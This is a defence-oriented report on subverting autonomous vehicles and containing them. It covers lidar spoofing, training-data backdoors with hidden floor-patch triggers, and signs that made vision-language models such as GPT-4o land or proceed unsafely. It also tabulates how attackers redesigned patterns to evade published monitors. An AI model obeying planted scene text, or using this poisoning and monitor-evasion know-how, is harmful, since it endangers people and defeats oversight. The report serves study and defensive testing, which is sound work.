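A lidar scanner measures distances by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. An attacker who fires well-timed pulses into the scanner can make it record objects that aren't there. These false objects can also corrupt the vehicle's estimate of its position, because many ground robots track their movement by matching each scan with the previous one. If a false wall moves between scans, the software may register this as movement of the vehicle.

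In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) attacked three such positioning programs with a false wall that moves back and forth. They simulated the attack on recorded drives, from 100 positions along each of three courses. The attack shifted the estimated position by at least 3 metres in 87% of cases, compared with 23% for an older method that used a stationary wall.

They then attacked a real scanner indoors, using a device that followed it as it moved. They measured a success rate near 100% by running the software 100 times on each recording, not by making 100 separate attacks. The scanner was only collecting data, so no vehicle drove off course. The attacker had no access to the software but knew the route and the scanner model, which an enemy watching a supply road could plausibly learn.

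Most other recent lidar attacks concern civilian road cars. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres with real ground vehicles, enough to put a car in the wrong lane. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes a cruder method that floods the scanner with rapid pulses until its picture is almost random. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that ordinary mirrors can deceive a car's lidar, though the tests were run at low speed in clear, dry weather. Dust and rough ground would probably make precise laser attacks harder, but a mirror beside a desert track does not have to be aimed at a moving target.

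*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that laser spoofing requires precise aiming, tight timing and continuous contact, which are hard to sustain against a moving vehicle. It studies an alternative in which malicious software already inside the scanner waits for a remote signal, which would make the sensor attack a supply-chain attack. Short range can also limit attacks on cameras. Xie and colleagues give a working distance of about 6 metres for one attack that projects light into a drone's cameras.

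### Hidden triggers in training data

A learned controller picks up the associations in its training examples. If an attacker adds examples that pair a certain mark with a left turn, the controller may learn to turn left at that mark and drive normally everywhere else. Acceptance tests will not reveal the problem unless they include the mark.

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, demonstrated a backdoor attack on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a lidar. They trained its controller in simulation, altering 5% of the training steps, and then ran it on the real robot indoors. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. Without the patch, the robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for an untampered controller. With the patch in view, it carried out the attacker's chosen action (turning, stopping or driving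 straight at an obstacle) in 83.5% of trials.

A buyer would probably not notice a drop of two percentage points. When the researchers altered 15% of the steps, the attack succeeded slightly more often, but normal performance fell to 81.6%, which gives an attacker good reason to alter fewer steps.

Nobody had interfered with the lidar, which could still detect the obstacles. The controller received data from both sensors but had apparently learned to ignore the lidar when the patch appeared. The test was far from field conditions, since the robot moved at no more than 0.22 metres per second among stationary obstacles.

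Huang and colleagues describe their attack as altering a small share of the training data, but their method also adds training steps that push the controller towards the attacker's chosen action. An enemy would therefore have to interfere with the training run itself. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, treats a compromised training process as a separate threat from corrupted data. Most of the robot attacks of this kind that it lists took place only in simulators.

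In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), corrupted training data alone misdirected a robot arm. The researchers added two corrupted demonstrations to 200 clean ones for each task, with an extra blue cup as the trigger. With the cup present, the arm carried out the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed at its own task in 72. It also failed in 32 of 80 trials without the cup, so the trigger probably caused only some of the failures.

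Checking the training examples by eye may not reveal the tampering. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes an attack that changes the pictures but not the recorded actions. To make a truck turn left at a mark, the attacker would add the mark to pictures from examples in which the human driver turned left. Every action would still look sensible to a reviewer.

### The same errors with no attacker

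Training data can cause dangerous mistakes even if nobody has tampered with it. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) reports trials in which a learned navigation system treated a log as passable because its training data had few similar examples. The system also failed to detect rocks under fallen leaves and drove into them. Another system, which judged terrain by shape alone, made the opposite mistake and treated grass and bushes as solid obstacles until it had no path left.

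Average accuracy can hide such gaps. If 50 of the 10,000 pictures in a test set show logs, software that gets every log wrong and everything else right scores 99.5%. In a forest, the same software could fail several times an hour. A force that trains its trucks on desert roads and then sends them to a wet, wooded country should expect errors like these.

The oil-depot strike at Rēzekne may be a military example, if the drones' software mistook Latvian oil tanks for Russian ones. An enemy can also exploit a gap in the training data that it did nothing to create, such as by laying logs across a track. Defenders can find these gaps more easily than hidden triggers, because a gap causes errors whenever the relevant conditions occur. Testers who sort their results by terrain, weather and season may notice that logs are a problem, but they are unlikely to try the one floor patch that an attacker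 chose as a trigger.

### Signs that a language model obeys

Some experimental vehicles choose actions, such as stopping or landing on a particular roof, using a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and outputs text. Developers hope such models will cope with situations missing from the training data. But the model also reads any writing in the scene and may treat it as guidance.

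In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) simulated a drone that had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, one clear and the other strewn with debris. The drone always chose the clear roof until the researchers put a sign on the cluttered one saying it was safe to land there. It then went to the cluttered roof in 92% of flights, even though the drone's height, the viewing angle and the lighting varied.

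They also tested a small robot car with another robot blocking its way. They assessed the commands that the models gave in response to photographs taken by the car's camera in different positions and lighting. Without a sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed in about 4% of cases. A printed sign on the obstacle raised this to 88%, and one beside it to 92%. InternVL, a smaller open model, made the same error in 17% of cases without a sign, 54% with a sign on the obstacle and 42% with one beside it. In one answer, GPT-4o identified a possible collision but still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

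The attackers did not have the models' weights, but they knew each model's standing instructions. The choice of words mattered more than the sign's appearance. In tests on still images of the landing scene with GPT-4o, poorly chosen words in carefully chosen colours succeeded 6% of the time, and well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 26% of the time. Well-chosen words in carefully chosen colours succeeded 73% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current models.

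A vehicle that ignored all writing would be safe from such signs, but it would also miss a minefield warning. Burbano and colleagues argue that requiring authentication fails in open settings, where a vehicle may need to obey a stranger directing traffic. A military vehicle has fewer legitimate commanders, so it could refuse any order that doesn't arrive over the signed command link. That would still not have saved the drone in the simulation, because the rooftop sign contained a false claim about the roof rather than an order.

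*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) proposes a defence that checks whether text is relevant before the model acts on it. In edited street photographs, the protected model ignored a billboard telling it to turn right but obeyed a "Road Closed" sign that the unprotected model missed. The billboard was a fairly easy test, since an enemy would write a sign that looked relevant to the mission.

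### Which defences survive an informed attacker

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail once the attacker knows about it. Few researchers test for this, but Xie and colleagues redesigned the umbrella pattern to evade three published defences, which all look for inconsistencies between video frames or between programs.

| Defence | Alarm rate, original attack | Alarm rate, attacker who planned for it |
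|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard: checks how the tracking box's shape and position change over ten frames | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES: compares the tracker with a person detector and a pose estimator | 88.8% | 52.4% |
| VisionGuard: looks for unexpected changes in the drone's motion | Not reported separately | Missed the attack at every setting tried |
| Comparing lidar motion with inertial sensors (Nagata and colleagues) | 97% | Not tested |

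VOGUES did best of the three checks, but it raised a false alarm in 66% of cases with an ordinary umbrella. A commander would soon switch off a system with that many false alarms. The redesigned patterns lost little of their effect on the tracker, but these tests used recorded video and a simulator. The pattern that worked on commercial drones was not one of the redesigned ones, so nobody has yet shown an umbrella that both evades the checks and draws in a commercial drone.

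Sensors that fail in different ways are a more promising defence, but only if the software compares their readings properly. Two of the three positioning programs that Nagata and colleagues attacked combined lidar with inertial measurements, and both still failed. A separate program detected the attack by comparing the same inertial sensor's record with the lidar's. About 4% of its alarms were false. After raising an alarm, the program ignores the lidar and navigates by inertial sensors until the attack ends, which should be soon if the enemy has only one device beside the road.

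An attacker who knew about this check could presumably evade it by moving the false wall more gradually, as a satellite spoofer does with a false position. The result also comes only from simulation, and the researchers found it hard to choose the alarm settings for an unfamiliar course. A simpler precaution is to buy scanners that vary the timing of their pulses, so that an attacker can't easily predict when a false pulse will pass as genuine. Nagata and colleagues consider these scanners effective against injected objects. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, finds that several lidar attacks cause a collision or a wrong position only when lidar dominates the combined estimate.

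Developers can also train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them. This has worked mainly for software that labels objects, and Xie and colleagues knew of no equivalent for trackers. Burbano and colleagues left this kind of training for future work. The training also works best against attacks that resemble the examples, so an enemy who captured a vehicle could use it to search for a different kind of attack.

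*Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, an Idaho National Laboratory report on reactor control, identifies training data and training environments as obvious targets, and its research teams built working attacks on learned components. The main precaution against poisoning is data provenance, a record of where each training example came from and who has changed it. A force can sign the approved dataset and retrain the model from that copy on a machine it controls. But provenance doesn't reveal a mark that was in the scene before the camera recorded it. If an army retrains its vehicles on video from the front, the enemy can influence the training data by arranging what the cameras record.

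Software that flags unfamiliar inputs can also miss a trigger. If it learns what is normal from the poisoned dataset, it may treat the trigger as normal. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes a defense that looks for triggers in parts of the image irrelevant to the task and blanks them out before the image reaches the controller. This suits an arm at a workbench better than a truck, which needs to see the whole road, including any part where a trigger may be lying.

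### Are paint, smoke and decoys enough?

Sceptics doubt that an enemy would bother with such attacks. Smoke blinds cameras regardless of the software behind them, and a dummy tank can fool a human analyst as well as a learned detector. Neither requires a copy of the target's model. Hartnett and colleagues, whose work Shrestha and colleagues discuss, tested printed patches against overhead detectors and concluded that the real threat may be lower than earlier studies suggested.

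A soldier with a tarpaulin could get much of the benefit of a decal optimised to defeat detection software, without knowing anything about the software. Shrestha and colleagues compared their decals with unoptimised objects of the same size, which most studies don't do. Between half and nine tenths of the detectors' failures would have happened with any such object on the roof. In another of their tests, a plain grey square defeated the software in 8.2% of cases and the printable decal in 12.7%.

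An attacker can easily afford to make the object. Xie and colleagues ordered their umbrellas from an online printing service. The hard part is knowing the target's software, because a pattern designed for one tracker usually did poorly against another. The pattern that worked on commercial drones looked like a small standing person, so it was arguably more a decoy than a subtle exploit. An enemy would have to redesign a more specialised pattern whenever the defender changed the model, unless the old and new models shared a weakness.

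Smoke and camouflage mostly stop a vehicle from seeing, which isn't subversion. A decoy can subvert a vehicle by attracting a missile or causing a scout to return with a false report, but it can't easily make a truck turn left at a chosen junction, as a hidden trigger might. Xie and colleagues printed reduced photographs of the tracked person on an umbrella. The photographs worked about two thirds as well as the optimised pattern in familiar scenes, but only about a third as well with a new person in a new place.

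For vehicles in service now, decoys and obstacles probably deserve more attention than printed patterns, because they work at longer range and require no knowledge of the software. Poisoning training data is less likely, but it could affect every vehicle that uses the same model, so it should rank among the most severe threats. The sceptics' argument about cost is weaker for vehicles that use language models to plan, because a painted sign is as cheap as camouflage and can direct such a vehicle to a place the enemy has chosen.

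## Onboard limits and operating rules that contain a subverted vehicle

Onboard limits and operating rules restrict what a vehicle can do after an attack or a fault has got through. For example, if a trigger hidden in the training data makes a truck turn off the supply road, a separate device on board can stop the truck before it gets far, even if nobody has discovered the trigger. An enemy can get past each limit or rule by corrupting the measurement, clock, key or person it relies on.

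### A simple controller that overrules a complex one

In run-time assurance, a simple, trusted monitor overrides a complex controller that is about to take the vehicle outside set limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the method with the rescue of an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out during a hard turn, and the jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

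The monitor uses only the vehicle's position, its motion and the complex controller's latest command, so it works the same way whether that controller is a person, a learned program or a program that an enemy has corrupted. Engineers can therefore prove that the monitor works without understanding the complex controller, and they don't have to repeat the proof after every software update.

A common version is the Simplex architecture. A complex controller and a simple safety controller each compute commands from the sensor data, and a decision module chooses which commands reach the motors. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex, highly optimised main controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within limits that the simpler design could handle. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient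 Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) applies the same design to a drone under attack.

The decision module has to switch to the safety controller while that controller can still recover the vehicle. Engineers normally prove in advance that it can. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. Before accepting a command, the software works out whether the safety controller could still keep the vehicle safe afterwards. In one case study, this provably kept groups of F-16s from colliding, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

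None of this helps if hostile software can switch the monitor off. The monitor needs its own protected computer or compartment, and its own connection to the brakes.

Run-time assurance also needs limits that protect the mission. Most run-time assurance is designed to prevent crashes, but a subverted truck can drive to an enemy camp without hitting anything. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the method to mission errors. It checks whether a command would take the vehicle into a restricted region, make it miss a checkpoint or leave too little of its budget to finish. For a military truck, the restricted region could be everything outside the agreed corridor.

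### Where to put the switching point

A vehicle can be within its limits but no longer able to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed yet but which no controller can stop in time. The monitor therefore has to act at the last point from which the vehicle can still stop, rather than at the boundary.

Suppose a truck is heading straight for the edge of its corridor at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour. The monitor and brakes take half a second to respond. During that time a hostile controller might accelerate, so the calculation has to assume it does, at 2 metres per second squared. The brakes then slow the truck by 3 metres per second squared on gravel. The position estimate may be wrong by 5 metres. The truck needs a distance of

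*D* = *e* + *vt* + ½*bt*² + (*v* + *bt*)² ÷ (2*a*)

where *e* is the position error, *v* the speed, *t* the response time, *b* the acceleration during that time and *a* the braking rate. This gives 5 + 7.5 + 0.25 + 42.7, or about 55 metres. If the monitor waits until the truck is 40 metres from the edge, the truck may cross it. If it acts at 100 metres, the truck will stop for many harmless swerves.

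Speed affects the distance most, raising it from about 30 metres at 10 metres per second to about 89 at 20. In mud that halves the braking rate, the truck needs 98 metres at 15 metres per second, so a monitor set for gravel would let it overrun by more than 40 metres. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such guarantees fail when the real vehicle differs significantly from the model. Engineers should set the monitor for the worst surface they expect, or have the truck measure its grip and slow down.

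A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so its backup has to turn it away from the boundary. At 30 metres per second and a 30-degree bank, its turning radius is about 160 metres. If the aircraft takes one second to respond, the backup has to command the turn about 190 metres before the boundary in still air, or about 290 metres before it in a wind of 10 metres per second blowing towards the boundary. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) derives controls that handle a boundary and other aircraft together. It also cites ASTM F3269, an industry standard for run-time assurance on aircraft, which a buyer could write into a contract.

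All these margins assume that position errors are small. If slow spoofing has shifted the truck's estimated position by 300 metres, the monitor, even if it calculates correctly, will start braking when the truck is already 245 metres outside the corridor and stop it up to 50 metres further on. The monitor should therefore have a position estimate that doesn't depend on a receiver that can be spoofed, for example one based on wheel measurements and occasional landmarks. It should also assume the truck is at the most dangerous position within the combined error. That error grows between landmarks, so the usable corridor shrinks and the truck eventually has to slow down or stop. This is inconvenient but safer than relying on a margin that ignores the error.

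### Interlocks, deadlines and handovers

A weapon interlock prevents firing unless certain conditions hold. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) gives the rule that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is rotating as a simple example of something engineers can prove. The proof relies on the sensor that reports the turret's movement. If the sensor's readings reach the interlock through the main computer, an intruder in that computer can falsify them and fire the weapon. The interlock should read the sensor directly and cut power to the firing circuit itself.

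Rules about location are harder to enforce than rules about turret movement because position is easier to falsify. An attack drone could keep its warhead unarmed unless two independent navigation sources placed it in the target area. That might have reduced the danger from the Ukrainian drones that strayed into the Baltic states. But Russia jams satellite navigation around the ports that Ukraine attacks, so a Ukrainian commander could reasonably refuse the rule because it might also have disarmed many drones that were on course.

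Designers have long limited where and for how long a weapon may attack. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the American think tank CNAS, describes LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared that it would hit the wrong target, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would also have cost more and introduced new vulnerabilities.

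A time limit makes a vehicle's authority expire unless an operator renews it. An armed drone flying at 50 metres per second can go 30 kilometres in ten minutes but only 6 in two, so a shorter limit reduces how far a diverted drone can fly while armed. But with a two-minute limit, an enemy can disarm the drone by jamming its link for two minutes. Renewal messages need the same authentication and replay protection as any other order. The drone should measure elapsed time with its own clock, since a spoofer can falsify satellite time, and restarting its computer should not reset the count. An ordinary quartz clock is accurate enough, since it drifts by less than a second an hour.

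To avoid a gap in control when one station hands a vehicle to another, the vehicle should keep following the first station's orders until the second accepts control, and then reject them. That prevents two crews from giving contradictory orders and locks out the first station if the enemy captures it later. But if the first station is broken or already in enemy hands, it may never release the vehicle. The Fire Scout's operators needed a second station for this reason. A third party, such as the brigade headquarters, can hold a separate key that transfers control even if the first station doesn't release the vehicle. The security of this arrangement depends on how well the headquarters protects that key.

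### Disabling a vehicle that nobody controls

If the other limits fail, the owner may want to disable the vehicle remotely. The order has to reach the vehicle over a link the enemy may be jamming, and take effect even if hostile software controls the main computer.

*Security Engineering Project* (Horowitz, Beling and colleagues, 2015) describes the precautions on a small research aircraft at the Georgia Tech Research Institute. A switch could cut power to the whole payload if the payload interfered with the flight. The switch worked through the autopilot, so it could contain a compromised camera but not a compromised autopilot. Testers could also take over through separate radio links, including one for a safety pilot on the ground. This arrangement suits a test range, where a person can see the aircraft.

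The autopilot could also automatically circle at a chosen place and eventually land if it received no signal from the ground for a set time. If it lost satellite navigation for too long, it could end the flight by closing the throttle and spiralling down, or by opening a parachute if the aircraft had one. These are sensible civil precautions because they keep a lost aircraft away from airliners, but in a war an enemy could use them to bring the aircraft down by jamming alone.

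Destroying the vehicle from outside avoids the need for an onboard self-destruct signal that an enemy might steal. The United States destroyed one of its own Reapers this way after a forced landing in the Middle East. The owner must know where the vehicle is and have a weapon in range. For most vehicles, erasing the keys and stored routes provides much of the benefit of destroying the vehicle, and if an enemy triggers the erasure by mistake or on purpose, the owner still has a repairable vehicle.

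### Confirming changed orders

Sentinel, a monitor from researchers at the University of Virginia, looks for behaviour that makes no sense given how the vehicle works. The researchers named the approach System-Aware because it depends on detailed knowledge of the design. One part of Sentinel monitors the aircraft's autopilot for changes to the route, while another part, on the ground, records the operator's keystrokes. If the route changes without the operator having typed a change, Sentinel warns of a possible attack and can then restore the original route from a protected store.

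The university and Georgia Tech flew this system at Blakely, Georgia, in October 2014. Their simulated attacks changed the aircraft's route, corrupted its position data and misdirected its camera. One also altered the operator's display so that the aircraft appeared to be on course when it was not. Horowitz and colleagues report that Sentinel countered the attacks in flight. The same team designed both the attacks and the defences, so this is weaker evidence than the HACMS trials, where an outside red team carried out the attacks.

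The check on position data compared three sources, the autopilot and two others with their own satellite receivers. It detects data falsified inside the aircraft, but a radio spoofer outside could mislead all the receivers, and the three sources would then agree on the wrong position. The check on orders has a similar gap, because an operator who types the wrong destination produces keystrokes that match the order.

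Sentinel is also a target. AFCEA's *Cybersecurity for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Missions*, an article by the project's leader, Barry Horowitz, explains how the team protected it. The prototype used three makers' circuit boards, three operating systems and three versions of the monitoring software, and compared their results. Every few seconds it randomly changed which of them was in control. Each monitoring function took only 300 to 500 lines of code. Horowitz also describes a check, still in development at the time, that would refuse a major change of mode unless the chain of command had followed its own procedure. An attacker would have to break into the commanders' computers as well as the vehicle's.

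### What pilots did when Sentinel reported an attack

Detecting an attack helps only if someone responds well. Around the time of the flights, the university and the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, ran simulated missions with serving drone pilots at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Sentinel alerted the pilots to an attack and suggested a remedy, such as restoring a waypoint or switching from GPS to inertial navigation, which was less accurate but more trustworthy.

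The pilots found the warnings useful but didn't always do what the researchers had expected. One would still have ended the mission after Sentinel dealt with the attack, fearing that more of it was to come. Another wanted a cybersecurity expert on hand during the flight. A third worried that the enemy might have attacked Sentinel itself, and that its advice might lead to a worse decision. Beling (2016), another of the researchers, adds in a set of slides that the operators preferred to keep a human involved in the decision.

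These are individual reactions, and the full study is available only by request to the government. The pilot who wanted to turn back was being reasonable, because discovering one attack is some evidence of others. But an enemy could exploit that caution by mounting one crude attack that Sentinel was sure to catch.

*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment in which 32 Air Force officers went through eight scenarios with an unmanned ground vehicle. When Sentinel raised an alert but there was no attack, Gay and colleagues rated 95.3% of the officers' responses as highly desirable. When there was an attack but no alert, the officers grew suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Gay and colleagues rated 17.2% of these responses as less desirable and a further 21.9%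 as relying too much on the system.

In this experiment a missed attack did more harm than a false alarm, which is a reason to set the monitor to warn readily. But we can't tell from eight scenarios how officers would treat an alert after months of false ones. More suspicious officers also performed worse overall, in both their decisions and their speed, so simply training people to distrust the vehicle probably won't help.

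An aircraft flying at 30 metres per second covers 900 metres in the half minute its pilot might take to decide on a response. As a compromise, the monitor can start an automatic response at once and let the pilot approve or reverse it. But the pilot's display may be unreliable. Kim, Horowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems*, point out that an attack can spread through connected subsystems, and one of the attacks in the Georgia flights altered what the operator saw. A pilot with a corrupted display may approve the wrong option, so the warning should appear on a separate screen.

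### When the enemy wants the vehicle to stop

Every limit described so far makes the vehicle react when it senses danger, and an enemy can fake that danger. Haugh and colleagues warn that illusions of nearby objects could repeatedly trigger an unmanned aircraft's collision avoidance, and that this might work much better than it would on a human pilot. Without defeating the safety system, an enemy could use a false obstacle to halt a truck beside an ambush, or interference to send a scout home when its unit most needed it.

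Forcing an aircraft to turn for home gains an attacker less than taking it over, but stopping a lone truck gains no less than taking it over, because the enemy can then collect it.

Suppose that stopping a truck after an alarm loses one load of ammunition on average, and that letting a subverted truck continue does as much harm as losing ten, because it might drive into a village. Stopping then makes sense if more than one alarm in ten is genuine. An enemy who can easily cause false alarms will push the share of genuine alarms below one in ten. The commander will then be tempted to have the trucks ignore alarms, and the enemy can follow with a real attack.

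The first response to an alarm should be reversible and do little harm if the alarm is false. In the earlier example, slowing from 15 to 3 metres per second cuts the truck's stopping distance from 55 metres to about 9, and the truck can speed up again once a second sensor shows that the road is clear. An aircraft that holds its fire loses perhaps one target. Such responses are worth having even if most alarms are false. Stopping for good, landing or self-destruction should need confirmation from an independent source, because an enemy would most like to trigger those responses.

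The right choice depends on the mission, and the commander has to make it beforehand because the vehicle may be out of contact when the decision is needed.

| Vehicle | If it stops | If it continues | Degraded mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply truck | Safe beside armed soldiers, easy to capture alone | May hit people or reach the enemy | Slow down, refuse new destinations and stay behind the crewed truck |
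| Armed aircraft | Cannot stop; ending the flight may kill people below | May strike friendly troops | Hold fire and fly to an agreed area without satellite navigation |
| Small scout drone | A cheap loss | May send false pictures that lead soldiers into an ambush | Keep flying, but mark its reports as unreliable |
| One-way attack drone | Falls with a warhead aboard | May hit a neighbouring country | Disarm and head for empty ground or sea |
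| Minehunting submarine | May surface where the enemy can take it | May leave mines unfound and report the area clear | Retrace its recorded route by inertial navigation and mark the survey as incomplete |

The scout is the hardest of these to contain because it does harm through misleading reports, which no boundary or interlock prevents.

### What the rules require

The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Designers must match safety features, tamper protection and cybersecurity to the possible consequences of the weapon hitting the wrong target or an unauthorised party interfering with it. Trained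 operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off, and the department must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour.

The directive's definition of failure covers jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyberattacks and infiltration of suppliers as well as coding errors and human mistakes. This breadth is sensible because a commander needs protection from a stray weapon whatever the cause. The directive states that the aim of minimising failure is to keep risk acceptable while still meeting the mission's objectives, so it doesn't mean never firing.

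DoD Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, so it excludes resupply trucks, even though a heavy truck can kill people. It also doesn't prescribe what a weapon should do when it loses its communications link, or require that a person be able to intervene throughout an attack. CNAS made the point about intervention in reference to the 2012 version, and the 2023 version keeps the same standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

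The text may also change soon. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later the US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite, and asked how the Pentagon would offset any change that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, but anyone relying on the 2023 text should check that it is still current.

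British and NATO rules are more general. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, summarises the British standard of November 2024 as "appropriate human oversight", and quotes NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, as requiring appropriate judgement and care and clear human responsibility. These standards establish who is responsible for a weapon that goes astray, but the buyer still has to specify how far from a boundary the vehicle brakes, how long its authority lasts and what it does when its navigation sources conflict.

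## How to define and run the test

A buyer who has decided where the truck brakes and when its authority expires still has to find out whether those limits hold against an enemy. No test can show that the truck is secure against every enemy and every method, including methods nobody has invented, because a test covers only the attacks that particular people try over a few weeks. The word "secure" also leaves open what counts as a failure, since a truck that stopped at every burst of static would be very hard to divert but would deliver nothing.

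Testers need a claim narrow enough for a trial to refute. It should state that an attacker with a given level of access and a given amount of time will cause a specified outcome, on a particular vehicle and mission, no more often than a stated rate. If the claim survives the trial, readers can tell from its wording which attackers and outcomes the trial did not cover.

### The claim for the resupply truck

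For the illustrative convoy of one crewed truck and five unmanned followers, the claim might read as follows. All the values are examples.

| Part of the claim | Value |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The convoy with exactly the software, maps and settings that the army will field |
| Mission | 80 kilometres of desert road at night, fully loaded |
| Attacker | A four-person electronic warfare team that has studied a captured truck for six months but has no current keys |
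| Time | Ten minutes within radio range on each pass |
| Outcome | Any follower leaves the agreed corridor, or follows a vehicle other than the lead truck for more than ten seconds |
| Rate | At most 5% of attacked passes, with 95% confidence |

This covers one row of the truck's threat table, in which several followers leave the route together. The other rows need their own claims, and some need a different kind of test. For instance, night drives would not show whether a returned truck can infect the fleet. To find out, testers would have to put a harmless marker program on one truck and see whether it reaches the workshop's diagnostic computer.

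The commander has to choose the rate, because it depends on how many losses the army can bear. If the enemy attacks 20 convoys a year, a rate of 5% means one diverted convoy a year on average, and 1% means one every five years.

Five measures then describe each pass.

| Measure | How to record it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Control lost | The test range's own trackers show the outcome defined above | No such pass in 60 |
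| Time to detection | From the first false signal until the truck or its crew reports a problem | Two minutes or less on all 60 |
| Time to recovery | From that report until every follower is behind the lead truck with a confirmed position | 15 minutes or less on at least 54 |
| Mission completed | All five loads reach the right depot within two hours of schedule | At least 54 passes |
| Attacker's effort | Person-days, equipment and access used before the first success | None; testers report the figure |

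The range needs its own trackers because a successfully spoofed truck's navigation log shows the correct route even when the truck is off it. A truck that protects itself by stopping at everything fails the mission measure. For detection, testers should count the attacks detected within the time limit rather than average the detection times. If the convoy noticed 50 attacks after 20 seconds each and never noticed the other ten, the average over the detected attacks would still be 20 seconds.

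The schedule should also include passes with no attack, to measure false alarms, and passes with an accident, such as friendly jamming or an outdated route file. The crew shouldn't know which kind of pass to expect.

### How many passes are enough

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

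*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 60 clean passes, the bound is 4.9%, just under the rate in the claim. A bound of 1% requires 299 clean passes. For *n* clean passes, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. At five passes a night, 60 passes take 12 nights and 299 take about two months.

The same calculation applies to detection. If the convoy reports the problem in time on all 60 passes, the army can say with 95% confidence that the convoy would report at least 95% of attacks like those in the test in time.

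One failure in 60 passes raises the bound to 7.7%, and the convoy would then need 93 passes in total, with no further failures, to bring it below 5%. Running the extra 33 passes only after a failure gives a convoy with a true failure rate of 5% a second chance, and raises its probability of passing the test from 4.6% to 7.3%. The testers should therefore write down the stopping rule before the first pass.

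A zero-failure rule can also reject good vehicles. A convoy with a true failure rate of 1%, one-fifth of what the claim allows, has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 60 passes. An army that can run a longer test should plan one that tolerates a few failures, because it separates good convoys from bad ones more reliably.

All these figures assume independent trials. Five followers that receive the same false message and run the same software count as one trial. Passes on the same night share weather, crew and equipment faults. If 60 passes took place over ten nights and all the passes on a given night were certain to have the same result, the test would contain only ten independent trials, and the bound would be 26%.

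### An enemy who adapts

Even 299 independent passes would not establish a failure rate below 1% in war. The calculation assumes that attacks are random draws from a fixed mixture, but an enemy repeats the attacks that work.

Suppose the red team used ten methods on six passes each and all 60 attacks failed. The 4.9% bound applies to an enemy who picks among those methods at random. For an enemy who always uses the best of the ten, only six trials are relevant, and the bound is 39%. To bring it down to 4.9% for every method, the testers would need 60 passes with each, or 120 nights in all. An untried eleventh method could succeed every time, and repeating the first ten would not reveal it.

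A red team searches for a method of subverting the vehicle that works. A single success proves that such a method exists, and defenders can learn from the team's log how much effort it takes. A record such as "Two engineers took nine days, using one captured truck" is more useful to them than a success rate, because they can use it to judge which enemies could do the same and which step to make harder.

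A red team that finds nothing gives weaker evidence of security than it may seem. Suppose that a team of a given skill has the same chance of a breakthrough in every week of work. If the average time to success is *m* weeks, the chance of finding nothing in *T* weeks is e^(−*T*/*m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is about a third of *T*. Six weeks without a breakthrough, as in the HACMS trials, therefore show with 95% confidence only that the average is at least about two weeks. This model is crude, because a team's chance of success may fall once it has tried the easy ideas or rise once it understands the design.

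Two red teams that work separately can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. If one finds eight flaws, the other finds six and four appear on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4, or 12. The teams have found ten different flaws between them, so about two remain. This is probably an underestimate, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws.

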